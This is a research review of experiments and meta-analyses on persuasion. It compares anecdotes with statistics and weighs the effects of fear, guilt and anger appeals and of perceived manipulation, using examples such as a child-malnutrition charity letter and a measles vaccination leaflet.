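Taylor and Thompson studied vividness in general, which includes pictures, colourful wording and much else. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) has a narrower focus. It is a meta-analysis of 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics as evidence.

Anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or the outcome affected other people.

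This finding is good support for the view that emotion persuades when it suits the subject. A patient deciding about her own surgery may learn more from another patient's account than from a complication rate, while a council choosing a street lamp supplier may prefer the failure rate. But the studies differed in more than engagement, so the meta-analysis cannot show that engagement itself changed which kind of evidence was more persuasive.

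The rule also supports both of the charity's options. Malnutrition is a severe threat to health, which favours Amina's story, but it threatens someone else's child, which favours the statistics. The story may do well if donors think of their own children when they read about Amina. If they think of malnutrition as a distant problem, the number may do more to persuade them that it is serious. Persuading donors that malnutrition is serious is also different from getting them to give forty dollars, so the results on anecdotes do not contradict the failed replications on giving.

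### Personal experience in political argument

Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, asked 251 Americans what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience.

In one experiment, 177 people read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns, and who based their views either on something that had happened to them or on facts they had learned. Participants had more respect for the opponents who relied on personal experience (d = 0.38) and thought them more rational.

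A similar difference appeared in conversation. A member of the research team, posing as a passer-by, argued about gun policy with 153 people in public places in North Carolina. Coders judged how respectfully each person treated the team member, without knowing which kind of argument that person had heard. They found that people showed more respect when the team member described personal experiences.

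The advantage depended on the experience and the topic. An irrelevant misfortune, such as a bankruptcy cited in an argument about guns, earned no more respect than facts. Experiences of harm worked better than other relevant experiences. In an experiment that compared different kinds of discussion, experience beat facts only when people disagreed about a moral or political issue, and facts did just as well when the disagreement was about blenders.

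Facts also increased respect. In a study of 1,897 people, a Black woman who disagreed with participants about guns got an average respect rating of 5.40 when she gave personal experiences, 5.05 when she gave facts, and 4.70 when she gave no reason. A separate group of raters found the facts at least as specific and evocative as the experiences, so vividness is unlikely to explain why the experiences earned more respect.

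Kubin and colleagues attribute this to people finding personal experience harder to doubt. People can answer a statistic about gun deaths with another statistic, but few will tell a mother that a stray bullet did not hit her daughter. In a study about immigration, participants rated an ordinary person's experience as truer than a scientist's own research, and the research as truer than facts quoted by an ordinary person. They considered the scientist at least as rational as the person who described an experience, but respected the scientist slightly less.

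Kubin and colleagues report a pooled Hedges' g of 1.86 for respect across their experiments. The separate studies they describe are a better guide to the size of the effect, and they show much smaller differences, mostly between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. In transcripts of television interviews, guests who relied more on personal experience than on facts did not get significantly more respect overall.

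#### Respecting the speaker and adopting the view

None of these results shows that personal experience changes minds about policy. Kubin and colleagues say they set persuasion aside to study respect. A hunter may listen to the injured girl's mother, think her reasonable, and still vote against gun control.

Respect could lead to persuasion later, since people rarely learn from someone they despise. It could also replace persuasion, if a listener feels that hearing the mother out is enough. To find out, researchers would have to measure opinions about gun policy before and after the conversation, and preferably again some weeks later.

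Combining personal stories with facts looks promising for people who mainly want a civil argument. *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences* (Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski) reports four studies in two countries in which journalists and social media users could share facts about guns or climate policy and still increase tolerance if they added personal experiences. In Small and colleagues' experiment, however, adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations. The findings are compatible because tolerance of an opponent and donations to a child are different outcomes.

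### Do stories lower resistance?

Many researchers think a story can persuade people who would reject the same point as an argument. They usually give two reasons. Following a story takes attention, so a reader wondering whether the person in a charity's story will live has less left to dispute the charity's claims. Fransen and colleagues suggest that a story can also hide the intent to persuade.

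Stories may persuade by hiding their intent or by absorbing attention, and each would reduce resistance in a different way. If a story hides its intent, people don't use their persuasion knowledge, and they may also not feel the pressure that arouses reactance. If it absorbs their attention, they may argue less even when they know exactly what the charity wants. Because the purpose of Amina's story is plain, it can benefit from absorbing readers but hardly from hiding its intent.

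Kubin and colleagues cite research in which absorbing stories helped change political beliefs. They also cite a large study in which stories, combined with nonjudgmental listening, shifted views on contentious issues. That study is better evidence of persuasion than their own experiments on respect, though the listening may have caused much of the shift.

Meta-analyses only partly support the general claim. If stories routinely lowered people's resistance, they should persuade more than statistics on most subjects, but Freling and colleagues found that statistics persuaded more when people were not emotionally engaged. Absorption can explain this, since a story about something that bores people will not hold their attention. Hidden intent cannot easily explain it, because a dull story hides its purpose as well as a gripping one does. O'Keefe and Hoeken also found wide variation between studies,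 which is another reason not to expect stories to win every time.

These comparisons measure whether people agreed, and people can agree for reasons other than reduced resistance. For example, Kubin and colleagues' work suggests that a reader may pay full attention to a personal experience, recognise why the speaker mentions it, and still find nothing in it to dispute.

A charity could test whether Amina's story persuades because its intent is hidden or because readers are absorbed in it. It could tell some readers beforehand that the story is meant to persuade them, and distract others while they read. More arguing among the warned readers would mean that hidden intent had been helping the story persuade, while more arguing among the distracted readers would mean that absorption had been helping.

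### How a true story can mislead

An anecdote that nobody disputes can still mislead people. Frost (2020) uses the example of Fred, who takes a supplement, loses a lot of weight and tells everyone about it. Nobody hears from the other 99 people who take the supplement and stay the same weight.

Suppose one in every hundred people loses a lot of weight over the same months, whether or not they take the supplement. Then the supplement does nothing, even though Fred's story is true. If 10,000 people take it, about 100 will have a story like his, and the manufacturer can fill a website with honest testimonials. More stories would not help a reader judge the supplement. The reader needs to know how many people took it without success and what happened to people who never took it.

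The charity's staff can make the same selection without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose their clinic treats 1,000 children, and 600 recover after one course of treatment while 400 need a second. The staff choose Amina because she recovered quickly and her mother was happy to talk. Donors who read about her may conclude that forty dollars almost always cures a child, although nobody told them so.

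Readers can learn from a three-year-old's story what severe malnutrition does to a child and what it is like to carry her into a clinic, which they can't learn from the recovery rate. But her story is poor evidence of how often treatment succeeds, and no evidence of how many children would have recovered without treatment. Being moved by it does not help a reader tell these questions apart.

Memory may make the problem worse. In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) report that people recall stories more easily than statistics, which can bias their beliefs even when they have seen accurate figures. In *Speaking my truth*, Duke, Van Bavel and colleagues (2021) warn that personal experiences can bridge political divides but also mislead. An opponent's account of a shooting may deserve respect but still be a poor guide to which gun laws save lives.

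The charity can reduce the risk by choosing a child whose treatment was typical, or by printing the recovery rate next to her story. Small and colleagues' third experiment suggests that adding the rate would reduce donations. But if Rokia's story had no real advantage over statistics, as the replications suggest, the charity may lose little by including the rate.

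## Does stronger fear, guilt or anger turn people away?

The clinic that wants parents to vaccinate their children against measles could make its leaflet much more frightening by describing a child having seizures or printing a photograph of a child on a ventilator. Many people who write such material expect some fear to persuade more parents than none, but a great deal of it to make parents look away or throw the leaflet out. Others make the same claim about guilt and anger. Researchers call the claimed pattern an inverted U, because persuasion would rise and then fall as the emotion got stronger.

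### What would show an inverted U

The simplest equation for such a curve is:

persuasion = a + bx − cx²

Here x is the strength of the emotion and a is the level of persuasion without it. If b and c are both positive, persuasion rises until x reaches b / 2c and falls after that. If b is positive and c is zero, it keeps rising. Persuasion could also rise and then level off, which this equation does not describe well.

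Suppose the clinic gives one group of parents no leaflet and three other groups a mild, moderate or strong one. Without a leaflet, 50 parents in 100 agree to vaccinate, compared with 56 after the mild one, 62 after the moderate one and 57 after the strong one. This is an inverted U but not a boomerang, because more parents agree after the strong leaflet than without one.

The clinic would miss this pattern if it tested only two of the leaflets. It would conclude that extra fear makes almost no difference if it compared the mild and strong ones, or that fear puts parents off if it compared the moderate and strong ones. It needs to test at least three levels of fear in the same experiment. Combining two-level experiments is not enough, because one team's "moderate" message may frighten people less than another team's "low" one. The clinic should also ask parents how afraid they felt, in case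 the strong leaflet was no more frightening than the moderate one.

It would also need about 1,560 parents across the four groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of the typical size.

### Fear and the ability to act on it

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on dental care that varied in how frightening they were. The mildest lecture changed the students' reported habits the most. By itself, that result shows persuasion falling as fear rises, but an arch-shaped relationship would also require persuasion to rise with fear at lower levels.

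*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) describes the theory that grew out of this and related work. According to the theory, fear motivates people to follow a message's advice, so moderate fear works better than very little. But a message that is too frightening provokes "defensive avoidance", in which people stop paying attention, avoid similar messages, or find fault with the message. Under a rival theory, the linear model, more fear always persuades more people.

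The communication scholar Kim Witte gave a different account in 1992. In her extended parallel process model, the effect of fear depends on what people think they can do about the danger. Someone who reads the clinic's leaflet makes two judgments:

1. **How great is the threat?** This depends on how serious measles seems (severity) and how likely the reader's own child seems to catch it (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial, the reader ignores the leaflet.
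2. **Can I do anything about it?** A reader who feels threatened considers whether the vaccine works (response efficacy) and whether she can get it for her child (self-efficacy).

A parent who answers yes to the second question tries to control the danger, for instance by booking an appointment, while a parent who answers no tries to control the fear. He might tell himself that measles is rare nowadays, avoid thinking about it, or resent the clinic for frightening him.

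Suppose the clinic adds the photograph of the child on a ventilator. A mother who lives next door may book sooner. A father who believes there is a six-month waiting list sees no way to act on the extra fear soon, so he has more reason to deny the danger. If Witte is right, how much fear is too much depends on whether people believe they can act on it, so the clinic might do better to print its opening hours than to remove the photograph.

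### What the pooled experiments on fear show

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. People who saw the more frightening message had attitudes, intentions and behaviour more in line with what it advocated, with an average d of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). That equals an r of about .14, slightly larger than the typical effect of changing how a message is written.

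When a study had several possible comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had seen no message. Some of the 0.29 effect could therefore come from the information in a frightening message, such as the news that a vaccine exists, rather than from fear.

#### Does it help to tell people what to do?

Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such assurances. This supports Witte's idea that assurances make fear more persuasive. But the effect was still positive without them, which counts against a stronger version of his idea, that frightening people without assurances makes matters worse.

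The two averages come mostly from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Some experiments in the collection varied the advice within the same study, but their results conflict. In a 2009 anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, the more threatening message had almost no effect on intentions (d = −0.01) when efficacy was low and a large effect (d = 0.81) when it was high. But in a 1987 exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux, the threat worked at least as well with no assurances (d = 1.42) as with both kinds (d = 1.22), though each comparison involved only 40 women.

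In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) tested Witte's model with a Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, diabetes and similar illnesses. Their 230 participants in Mexico and Chile each had at least one unhealthy habit. Some watched only videos about the dangers, while others also received practical advice, either before or after the videos. The researchers found no significant differences between the three versions, although with fewer than 90 people in each group they could have missed a small one. People who felt more able to change had stronger intentions to change, but they also scored higher on denial, whereas the model would suggest a lower score.

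Denial and resentment may do less harm than the model implies. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who reacted more strongly against the labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. This may be because labels that annoy smokers are also harder to forget.

#### Is there too much fear?

Only 21 of the 248 samples included three or more levels of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level with the middle one and found an average difference of −0.05, where a negative number means the moderate message did better. They concluded that the effect of fear probably plateaus, after which more fear neither helps nor harms.

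The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes further than the evidence supports. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so going from moderate to high fear could wipe out a benefit the size of the average fear appeal's or nearly double it. The strong message did better in nine of the samples, the moderate message in ten, and they tied in two. The most extreme result, −2.58, came from 59 previously vaccinated people in a 1965 vaccination study.

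Witte's model might explain why the results vary so much, if strong fear helps people who can act and harms people who can't. Chu's 1966 study, one of the larger ones, used three levels of efficacy. The strong message beat the moderate one by 1.06 standard deviations when efficacy was low and by 0.36 when it was high, but did slightly worse (−0.18) at the middle level. Strong fear therefore did best at low efficacy, where the model predicts it should do worst.

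Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for types of fear appeal that did worse than their comparison messages and found none that reliably did. The closest were messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. Their average effect was −0.11, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18.

By contrast, *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* argues that frightening health messages rarely change behaviour in the desired way. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) that found negative effects. The disagreement is partly about which outcome to count. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that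 also stressed people's own risk improved all three.

Another gap in the evidence is that researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the frightening messages raised fear by a full standard deviation, which is a substantial increase, but nobody knows whether the "high" messages in the 21 key samples were much more frightening than the "moderate" ones. The results therefore offer the clinic some reassurance about describing measles plainly, but much less about using the photograph of the ventilator.

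### Guilt tends to bring anger with it

A guilt appeal can suggest that the reader has done something wrong, and people who disagree may feel angry instead of guilty. In *Guilt Appeals in Advertising: What Are Their Effects?* (1995), Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto studied 60 working mothers' responses to advertisements with low, moderate or high levels of guilt. Graton and Mailliez's *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* (2019) gives an example of the wording, from a dental floss advertisement that linked children's dental problems to mothers who neglect their children's teeth and urged readers, "do not let your family down!"

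The mothers felt most guilty after the advertisements that used a moderate level of guilt. As that level rose, their attitudes and their opinions of the companies got worse, and a mediation analysis suggested that anger was largely responsible.

Coulter and Pinto found that the mothers felt guiltiest after the moderate advertisement, but they liked the company best after the mildest one and less as the advertisements became more accusing. The inverted U was therefore in how guilty the mothers felt, although Graton and Mailliez treat the study as evidence of an inverted U in persuasion, with moderate guilt winning support and strong guilt losing it.

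#### Does felt guilt predict persuasion?

If too much guilt makes people reject a message, guilt appeals should persuade less in studies where they made people feel extremely guilty. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) tested this with a meta-analysis of 26 studies. More intense appeals made people feel guiltier (r = .29), but the amount of guilt they aroused had no linear or curved relationship with how much they changed attitudes and intentions.

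This result is evidence against a simple limit beyond which more guilt turns people away, although 26 studies may be too few to detect a slight curve. It is also evidence against the idea that a sender can persuade more people just by making them feel worse.

The same meta-analysis found that guilt appeals also cause anger. The average effect (r = .24, from only eight studies) was nearly as large as their effect on guilt, so a charity that makes its letter more accusing may arouse almost as much anger as guilt.

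#### Blame and a way to make amends

In *When guilt works*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared guilt appeals with neutral messages or tasks. They excluded studies that compared only different levels of guilt, so their results cannot show whether the relationship between guilt and persuasion is curved. Across 26 studies with 7,512 participants, the average effect was small but positive (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28, or r of about .09).

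That average includes effects on how guilty people felt, which is not a measure of persuasion. The effects were 0.14 on attitudes, 0.29 on intentions and 0.16 on behaviour. Ten of the studies aroused guilt by having people imagine or recall something, rather than with a persuasive message.

Appeals that blamed the audience for someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for those that only described the suffering. This difference fell just short of statistical significance when Peng and colleagues controlled for other features of the appeals, but it still suggests that the charity should be careful about adding a line such as "Children like Amina go hungry because people like you look away."

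Appeals that recommended a way to make amends had an average effect of 0.22, while those that did not had an average effect of −0.20, though only three studies left the recommendation out. This resembles the finding that advice helps fear appeals. The charity already makes such a recommendation by telling readers that forty dollars pays for one child's treatment.

The way a charity offers the remedy may matter too. Graton and Mailliez describe experiments in which guilt made people more helpful after a subtle suggestion about how to make amends. When the suggestion was blatant, guilty people tended to do the opposite. The researchers interpret this as reactance, much like the response to controlling language.

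Blame, anger and blatant requests explain the failures of guilt appeals better than the amount of guilt does. Blame can make an appeal seem unfair, as in the research on perceived manipulation, or feel like pressure. These studies do not separate the two effects.

Even the modest average may be too high. Published studies had an average effect of 0.22, but four unpublished ones averaged 0.01. The two studies of advertising and marketing averaged −0.11, and the only study that measured effects more than a week later found −0.03.

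### Anger at somebody else

Suppose the charity reports that corrupt officials stole the grain meant for Amina's district. Readers may become angry at the officials rather than the charity. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants. It covered anger that researchers had aroused on purpose and left out anger that was a side effect of another appeal, such as one to guilt.

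On average, anger had no significant effect on attitudes (r = −.03) or intentions (.06). It did affect behaviour (.15), but 11 of the 13 studies that measured behaviour were about negotiation. Negotiators may give way to an angry opponent, but this is weak evidence that anger would lead readers to donate.

#### The best evidence for an inverted U

In the 12 studies that measured both how angry people felt and how their attitudes changed, Walter and colleagues found that anger had a weak positive effect on attitudes until the angry group was about 0.40 standard deviations angrier than the neutral one (d ≈ 0.40). Beyond that, the effect declined and eventually became negative.

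In the equation above, the estimates were 0.31 for b and 0.49 for c, which puts the peak at 0.31 / 0.98, or about 0.3. But the standard error of b was 0.43, larger than the estimate itself, so the true value could easily be zero. If it is, persuasion falls from the start. The estimate of c was more reliable, at more than two and a half times its standard error. These studies are therefore better evidence that strong anger hurts persuasion than that mild anger helps.

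They also compare strong anger in some studies with mild anger in others. Because no one assigned these levels at random, the source of the anger may have varied along with its strength. Anger from something unrelated to the message, such as a memory the researchers had asked people to recall, made attitudes worse (−.09), while anger about the subject of the message had practically no effect (.03). If the unrelated sources also produced the strongest anger, the apparent curve could be due to the source of the anger rather than its strength.

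#### Anger and the quality of the argument

Mild anger may make people read more carefully, since they want to know what went wrong and who is responsible. People in a rage may be unable to weigh an argument at all. If both are true, strong arguments should have an advantage over weak ones only when people are not too angry. Walter and colleagues compared the effects of anger on attitudes in studies that had used both kinds of argument:

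| How angry people were | Effect with strong arguments (r) | Effect with weak arguments (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | .10 | −.04 |
| Moderate to high | −.01 | .06 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but it is based on six studies in the first row and five in the second, and the difference in the first row is borderline statistically significant.

Anger also did better when the message told people that a particular action would work (.07, compared with −.08 when it did not). Monique Turner's anger activism model predicts this, because anger prepares people to act and they then need something useful to do. The charity's story about stolen grain should therefore tell readers how they can help stop the thefts. Turner also expects very angry people who feel capable to be the most willing to act, which is hard to reconcile with a curve that turns down at a fairly low level of anger. Both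 could be true if most of the very angry people in the 12 studies felt powerless, but nobody has shown that they did.

#### Emotion that a writer displays

In the studies above, researchers tried to change what the audience felt, but readers also judge how emotional a writer seems. Yin, Bond and Zhang (2017), in *Keep Your Cool or Let It Out*, examined 418,415 reviews from Apple's App Store and ran a survey and two experiments. They found that a more excited or agitated tone made an otherwise flat review seem more helpful, but each further increase added less.

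They suggest that some energy shows the reviewer made an effort, while a great deal looks like gushing, venting or trying too hard to convince people. The pattern was stronger for practical products than for products bought for pleasure. This does not fit easily with Rocklage and Fazio's finding that emotional wording made reviews of practical products seem less helpful. The findings may differ because Yin and colleagues measured how energetic a review's language was, whereas Rocklage and Fazio measured how emotional its adjectives were. Yin and colleagues' result shows diminishing returns rather than a backfire, and a review that seems helpful has not necessarily persuaded anyone.

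### Two very large experiments

Most of the studies in these meta-analyses were small, so two experiments with tens of thousands of participants are a useful check. They can show whether adding emotion produced more of the response the sender wanted. They can't show whether that response follows a curve as the emotion gets stronger, because neither experiment used three levels of the same emotion.

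#### Losses and gains in the pandemic

Between April and September 2020, Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022) tested COVID-19 health messages on 15,929 people in 84 countries. Everyone read the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. Some also read that if they didn't follow the recommendations, they had much to lose and could endanger themselves and others. The rest read that if they did, they had much to gain and could protect themselves and others.

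The loss messages made people more anxious, with an average of 2.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the other group (d = 0.25). They did not significantly change anything else. Intentions to follow the advice differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and support for government measures differed by about as little. People who read the loss messages were 1.2 percentage points less likely to ask for more information. This last difference was not significant in the main analysis, but it was in most of the alternative analyses the researchers tried.

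The average intention was already 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. But that can't explain the whole result, because support for government measures and interest in more information had plenty of room to rise and did not. More likely, people were already frightened enough in 2020. A warning about losses from an unfamiliar disease might do more.

This was a mild failure by the standards of the three kinds of backfire. The extra anxiety brought no added benefit, but there was no clear sign that it moved people the other way. The experiment had no group that received neither frame, so it also can't show whether both messages helped equally or neither helped. The anxiety is still a harm, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

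#### Sharing a warning and acting on it

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, one of which aroused negative emotions. The experiment had 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which analyses 51,224 participants from 60 countries.

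The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort to help the environment. To measure effort, they let participants choose to do a tedious task, searching screens of numbers for particular combinations, to have trees planted.

The negative emotional message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Other approaches did best at strengthening beliefs (2.3%) and support for policies (2.6%). None of the 11 approaches, including the negative message, increased tree planting, the task that took effort, and several reduced it.

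Sharing a post takes a moment and gives people an outlet for what they feel, while the number task takes patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that the effects were largely limited to people who were not initially sceptical about climate change. Some people who shared the message may therefore have passed it on to others who already agreed.

### How fear, guilt and anger compare

The table shows the average effects as correlations to make them easier to compare. The comparison is still rough because researchers usually tested fear against no message or a less frightening one, but guilt and anger against something neutral.

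| Emotion | Average effect (r) | Conditions that seem to help | Evidence of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | About .14 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | Advice that people can follow; a one-time action, such as a vaccination; stress on people's own risk as well as the severity of the danger | No reliable backfire on average. High fear did about as well as moderate fear, but the 21 samples leave room for a sizeable loss or gain. |
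| Guilt | About .09 on all outcomes combined, including felt guilt | A way to make amends; no blame for the victim's suffering | Stronger appeals cause anger and, in one small study, worse opinions of the company. Felt guilt shows no curved relationship with persuasion. |
| Anger | −.03 on attitudes, .06 on intentions, .15 on behaviour (mostly in negotiations) | Anger about the subject of the message; strong arguments; an action that people believe will work | Attitudes got worse at higher levels of anger in a comparison of 12 studies. Unrelated anger also made them worse. |

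## Does feeling manipulated change what people do, or only what they think of the message?

A fundraiser who hears that some readers found Amina's photograph manipulative will want to know whether those readers gave less. The charity may decide to accept their suspicion if it lowers only their opinion of the letter, but if they also give less, the charity loses some of the money that sympathy brings in.

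### Sympathy and suspicion from the same photograph

*The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements* (Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro, 2022) reports five studies with 2,141 participants in total. Sad faces aroused both sympathy and suspicion of manipulation. People who felt more sympathy gave more, while those who were more suspicious gave less. Sad faces did not significantly change donations overall, but they worsened attitudes toward the campaign because suspicion tended to affect attitudes more than sympathy did.

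Kang and colleagues found the same effects in cause-related marketing, in which a company promises a donation when customers buy its product.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how one photograph can leave gifts unchanged and still lower people's opinion of the campaign. Suppose that people rate their sympathy, their suspicion and the campaign on seven-point scales:

| Reaction | Change caused by the sad face | Effect of each extra point on the gift | Effect of each extra point on the campaign's rating |
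|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | +0.5 points | +$0.40 | +0.2 points |
| Suspicion | +0.4 points | −$0.50 | −0.5 points |

A sad face raises the average gift by 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.20 through sympathy and lowers it by 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.20 through suspicion. If people give $1.50 on average after a neutral face, they also give $1.50 after a sad one. The campaign's rating gains 0.10 points through sympathy but loses 0.20 through suspicion, so it falls by 0.10.

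A charity could raise an extra $0.20 per person if its photograph still evoked sympathy but did not make people suspicious. The average gift alone doesn't show this, because it is about the same with or without the photograph.

The same average could also result from a split between donors. Perhaps half of them feel only sympathy and give $0.40 more, while the other half feel only suspicion and give $0.40 less. The charity should then send the sad photograph to the first half and a different one to the second. Comparing average gifts won't show whether donors are split or each feel both, although a split would usually make individual gifts vary more.

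The true effects on donations may not cancel exactly. The five studies averaged about 430 participants. A study of that size, with participants split between two faces, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about r = .13 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the .25 in Small and Verrochi's experiment with real money, but it could easily have missed one of the typical size, .10.

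Making the sad picture less prominent limited the damage to attitudes, perhaps because the tactic was harder to notice or because people paid less attention to the face. In the second case, the charity would also lose some sympathy.

### Donors who are on guard

Choi and Park (2021), in *How donor's regulatory focus changes the effectiveness of a sadness-evoking charity appeal*, studied donors who may be especially quick to become suspicious. They compared people with a prevention focus, who are on guard against mistakes, to those with a promotion focus, who think more about what they hope to achieve. Across six main studies and two supplementary ones, a prevention focus discouraged giving when the charity appealed to sadness but had no effect when it appealed to happiness or guilt.

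Choi and Park think sadness appeals leave people feeling helpless and less in control, which makes them more sensitive to tactics that might take a decision away from them. Vigilant donors become sceptical of the charity's motives, feel less sympathy, and give less.

Suspicion does more damage in Choi and Park's account than in the calculation above, because it also reduces the donor's sympathy, leaving less to offset the suspicion. In the calculation, a suspicious donor still feels the extra sympathy, which can make up for the suspicion.

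The guilt result counts against the simpler idea that wary people resist any emotional tactic they recognise. Guilt appeals are a familiar tactic, so people with a prevention focus should have resisted them too. Helplessness, which Choi and Park emphasise, could explain the difference if guilt leaves donors feeling they can still put things right.

In their own summary, published by CEIBS, the researchers go further and argue that sadness appeals are ineffective with donors from Eastern cultures because these donors tend to have a prevention focus. But *落泪成金?* (roughly, "Do tears turn to gold?"), a Chinese paper on charity appeals, reports, based on five experiments with material from the online platform Tencent Charity, that tears increased people's willingness to donate. People who say they are willing to donate may not do so, but the finding is a reason not to predict a donor's reaction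 from culture alone.

### Reviews that people dismiss and still follow

People can also think poorly of a message that influences them. Yin, Bond and Zhang (2021), in *Anger in Consumer Reviews*, showed this with complaints about online shops. In one, a customer who ordered a camera on 27 February with two-day delivery was still waiting for it on 23 March. The angry version described the same events but began "I feel so mad!" and ended "Let me tell you: I'm very angry!"

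Participants rated how helpful the reviews were and what they thought of the shop, both on nine-point scales. These are the average ratings from the first three experiments:

| Participants | Helpfulness, calm review | Helpfulness, angry review | Opinion of shop, calm review | Opinion of shop, angry review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 students | 6.75 | 6.08 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 58 students | 6.87 | 6.40 | 6.54 | 6.08 |
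| 153 students | 7.05 | 6.19 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

The angry reviews seemed less helpful but did more damage to the shops. In the second experiment, students read three reviews of each of two shops, including one complaint per shop, and then said where they would buy a camera. Of the 58 students, 37 preferred the shop with the calm complaint and 21 the shop with the angry one.

Readers found an angry review less helpful because they thought the reviewer was less rational, but that judgment did little to protect the shop. In the first experiment, anger directly lowered opinions of the shop by 0.50 points. Readers' lower rating of the review's helpfulness offset only about 0.09 points of that drop, and even this offset was statistically uncertain.

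Yin and colleagues suspect that readers link the anger with the shop in memory without thinking about it. To test this, they asked some participants to remember a seven-digit number while reading. Those participants rated the angry review almost as helpful as the calm one (7.26 against 7.33), while less burdened readers rated it clearly lower (6.95 against 7.52). Anger lowered opinions of the shop in both groups. Readers therefore seem to need spare attention to dismiss an angry review, but not to be influenced by it. The evidence that dismissing it takes attention is weaker, because anger's effect on helpfulness ratings differed between the groups by an amount that was only borderline significant. In another experiment, with 124 people recruited online, anger did not lower helpfulness ratings.

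These results are a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people to rate a message instead of measuring what they do after reading it. Rocklage and Fazio, for example, counted helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews, but a review that gets fewer votes can still put people off a product. Their experiments on buying are better evidence of influence.

The angry reviews differ from the charity's letter because readers judged the reviewers to be irrational, not manipulative, and an angry customer usually has nothing to sell. So the experiments show that people can be influenced by a message they rate poorly, but they don't show that suspicion of a fundraiser would do as little to weaken an appeal.

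### Which comes first, suspicion or rejection?

Kang and colleagues randomised the face but not readers' suspicion, and readers who have already decided not to give may call the photograph manipulative to justify that decision. If enough readers do this, suspicion will be correlated with smaller gifts even if it didn't reduce any. The average gift might then have stayed the same because the face hardly affected giving, not because two effects cancelled out.

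#### Judging the tactic by its cause

Research on nudges suggests that people judge a tactic by whether they like its purpose. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding anything, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers gave American adults and practising policymakers political examples of nudges, then asked how ethical such methods are in general. People rated the methods as more ethical when the examples matched their own politics than when they did not. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the partisan cues.

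People also saw nudges as more coercive and manipulative when they opposed the policy or the policymaker behind them, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Experienced policymakers showed the same bias.

This is strong evidence that disliking a cause can lead people to see manipulation. Someone who opposes foreign aid may object to Amina's photograph but accept an equally sad one in an appeal for a local hospital. That dislike does not explain why sad faces aroused more suspicion than neutral ones, since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of people who disliked the cause. But it does weaken the claim that suspicion reduced people's gifts.

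#### Turning suspicion down

A better test is to change how suspicious people are and see whether they give more or less. Choi and Park did this by keeping some participants busy with a memory task during the advertisement and telling others that the charity had a reputation for reliability. In both cases, participants with a prevention focus were no longer more sceptical or less generous than other participants.

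The memory task changed how much these donors gave, which it should not have done if they disliked giving and used suspicion as an excuse. But the memory task and the charity's reliability could both affect giving in other ways. A memory task interferes with other thoughts about the advertisement, and a reliable charity is more likely to spend a gift well, which is a reason to give whether or not the donor suspects a trick. Because these side effects differ, the matching results are better evidence that suspicion affected giving than either result alone.

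#### Turning suspicion up with a warning

Researchers have also tested the effect of warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 comparisons between people who were warned before a message and people who received it without a warning. The messages all argued against what people already believed. Warned people were less persuaded, with an average d of −0.38 (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.28), or an r of about −.19.

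In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people, warnings had an effect of −0.92 when it mattered a lot and −0.01 when it did not. In several of them, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as compulsory final exams, that would start soon or years later. A donor with no personal stake in malnutrition may be more like the students who would graduate before the exams began.

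Warning people about a message usually weakened its effect without pushing them away from its view. In seven comparisons, people who were warned and then received the message ended up slightly closer to its view, on average, than people who received no message (d = 0.21), although the studies varied so much that the true average could be zero. Warned people did move away from the message's view in two experiments that asked them to write down their thoughts after the warning and before the message. They ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from that view than people who received neither the warning nor the message.

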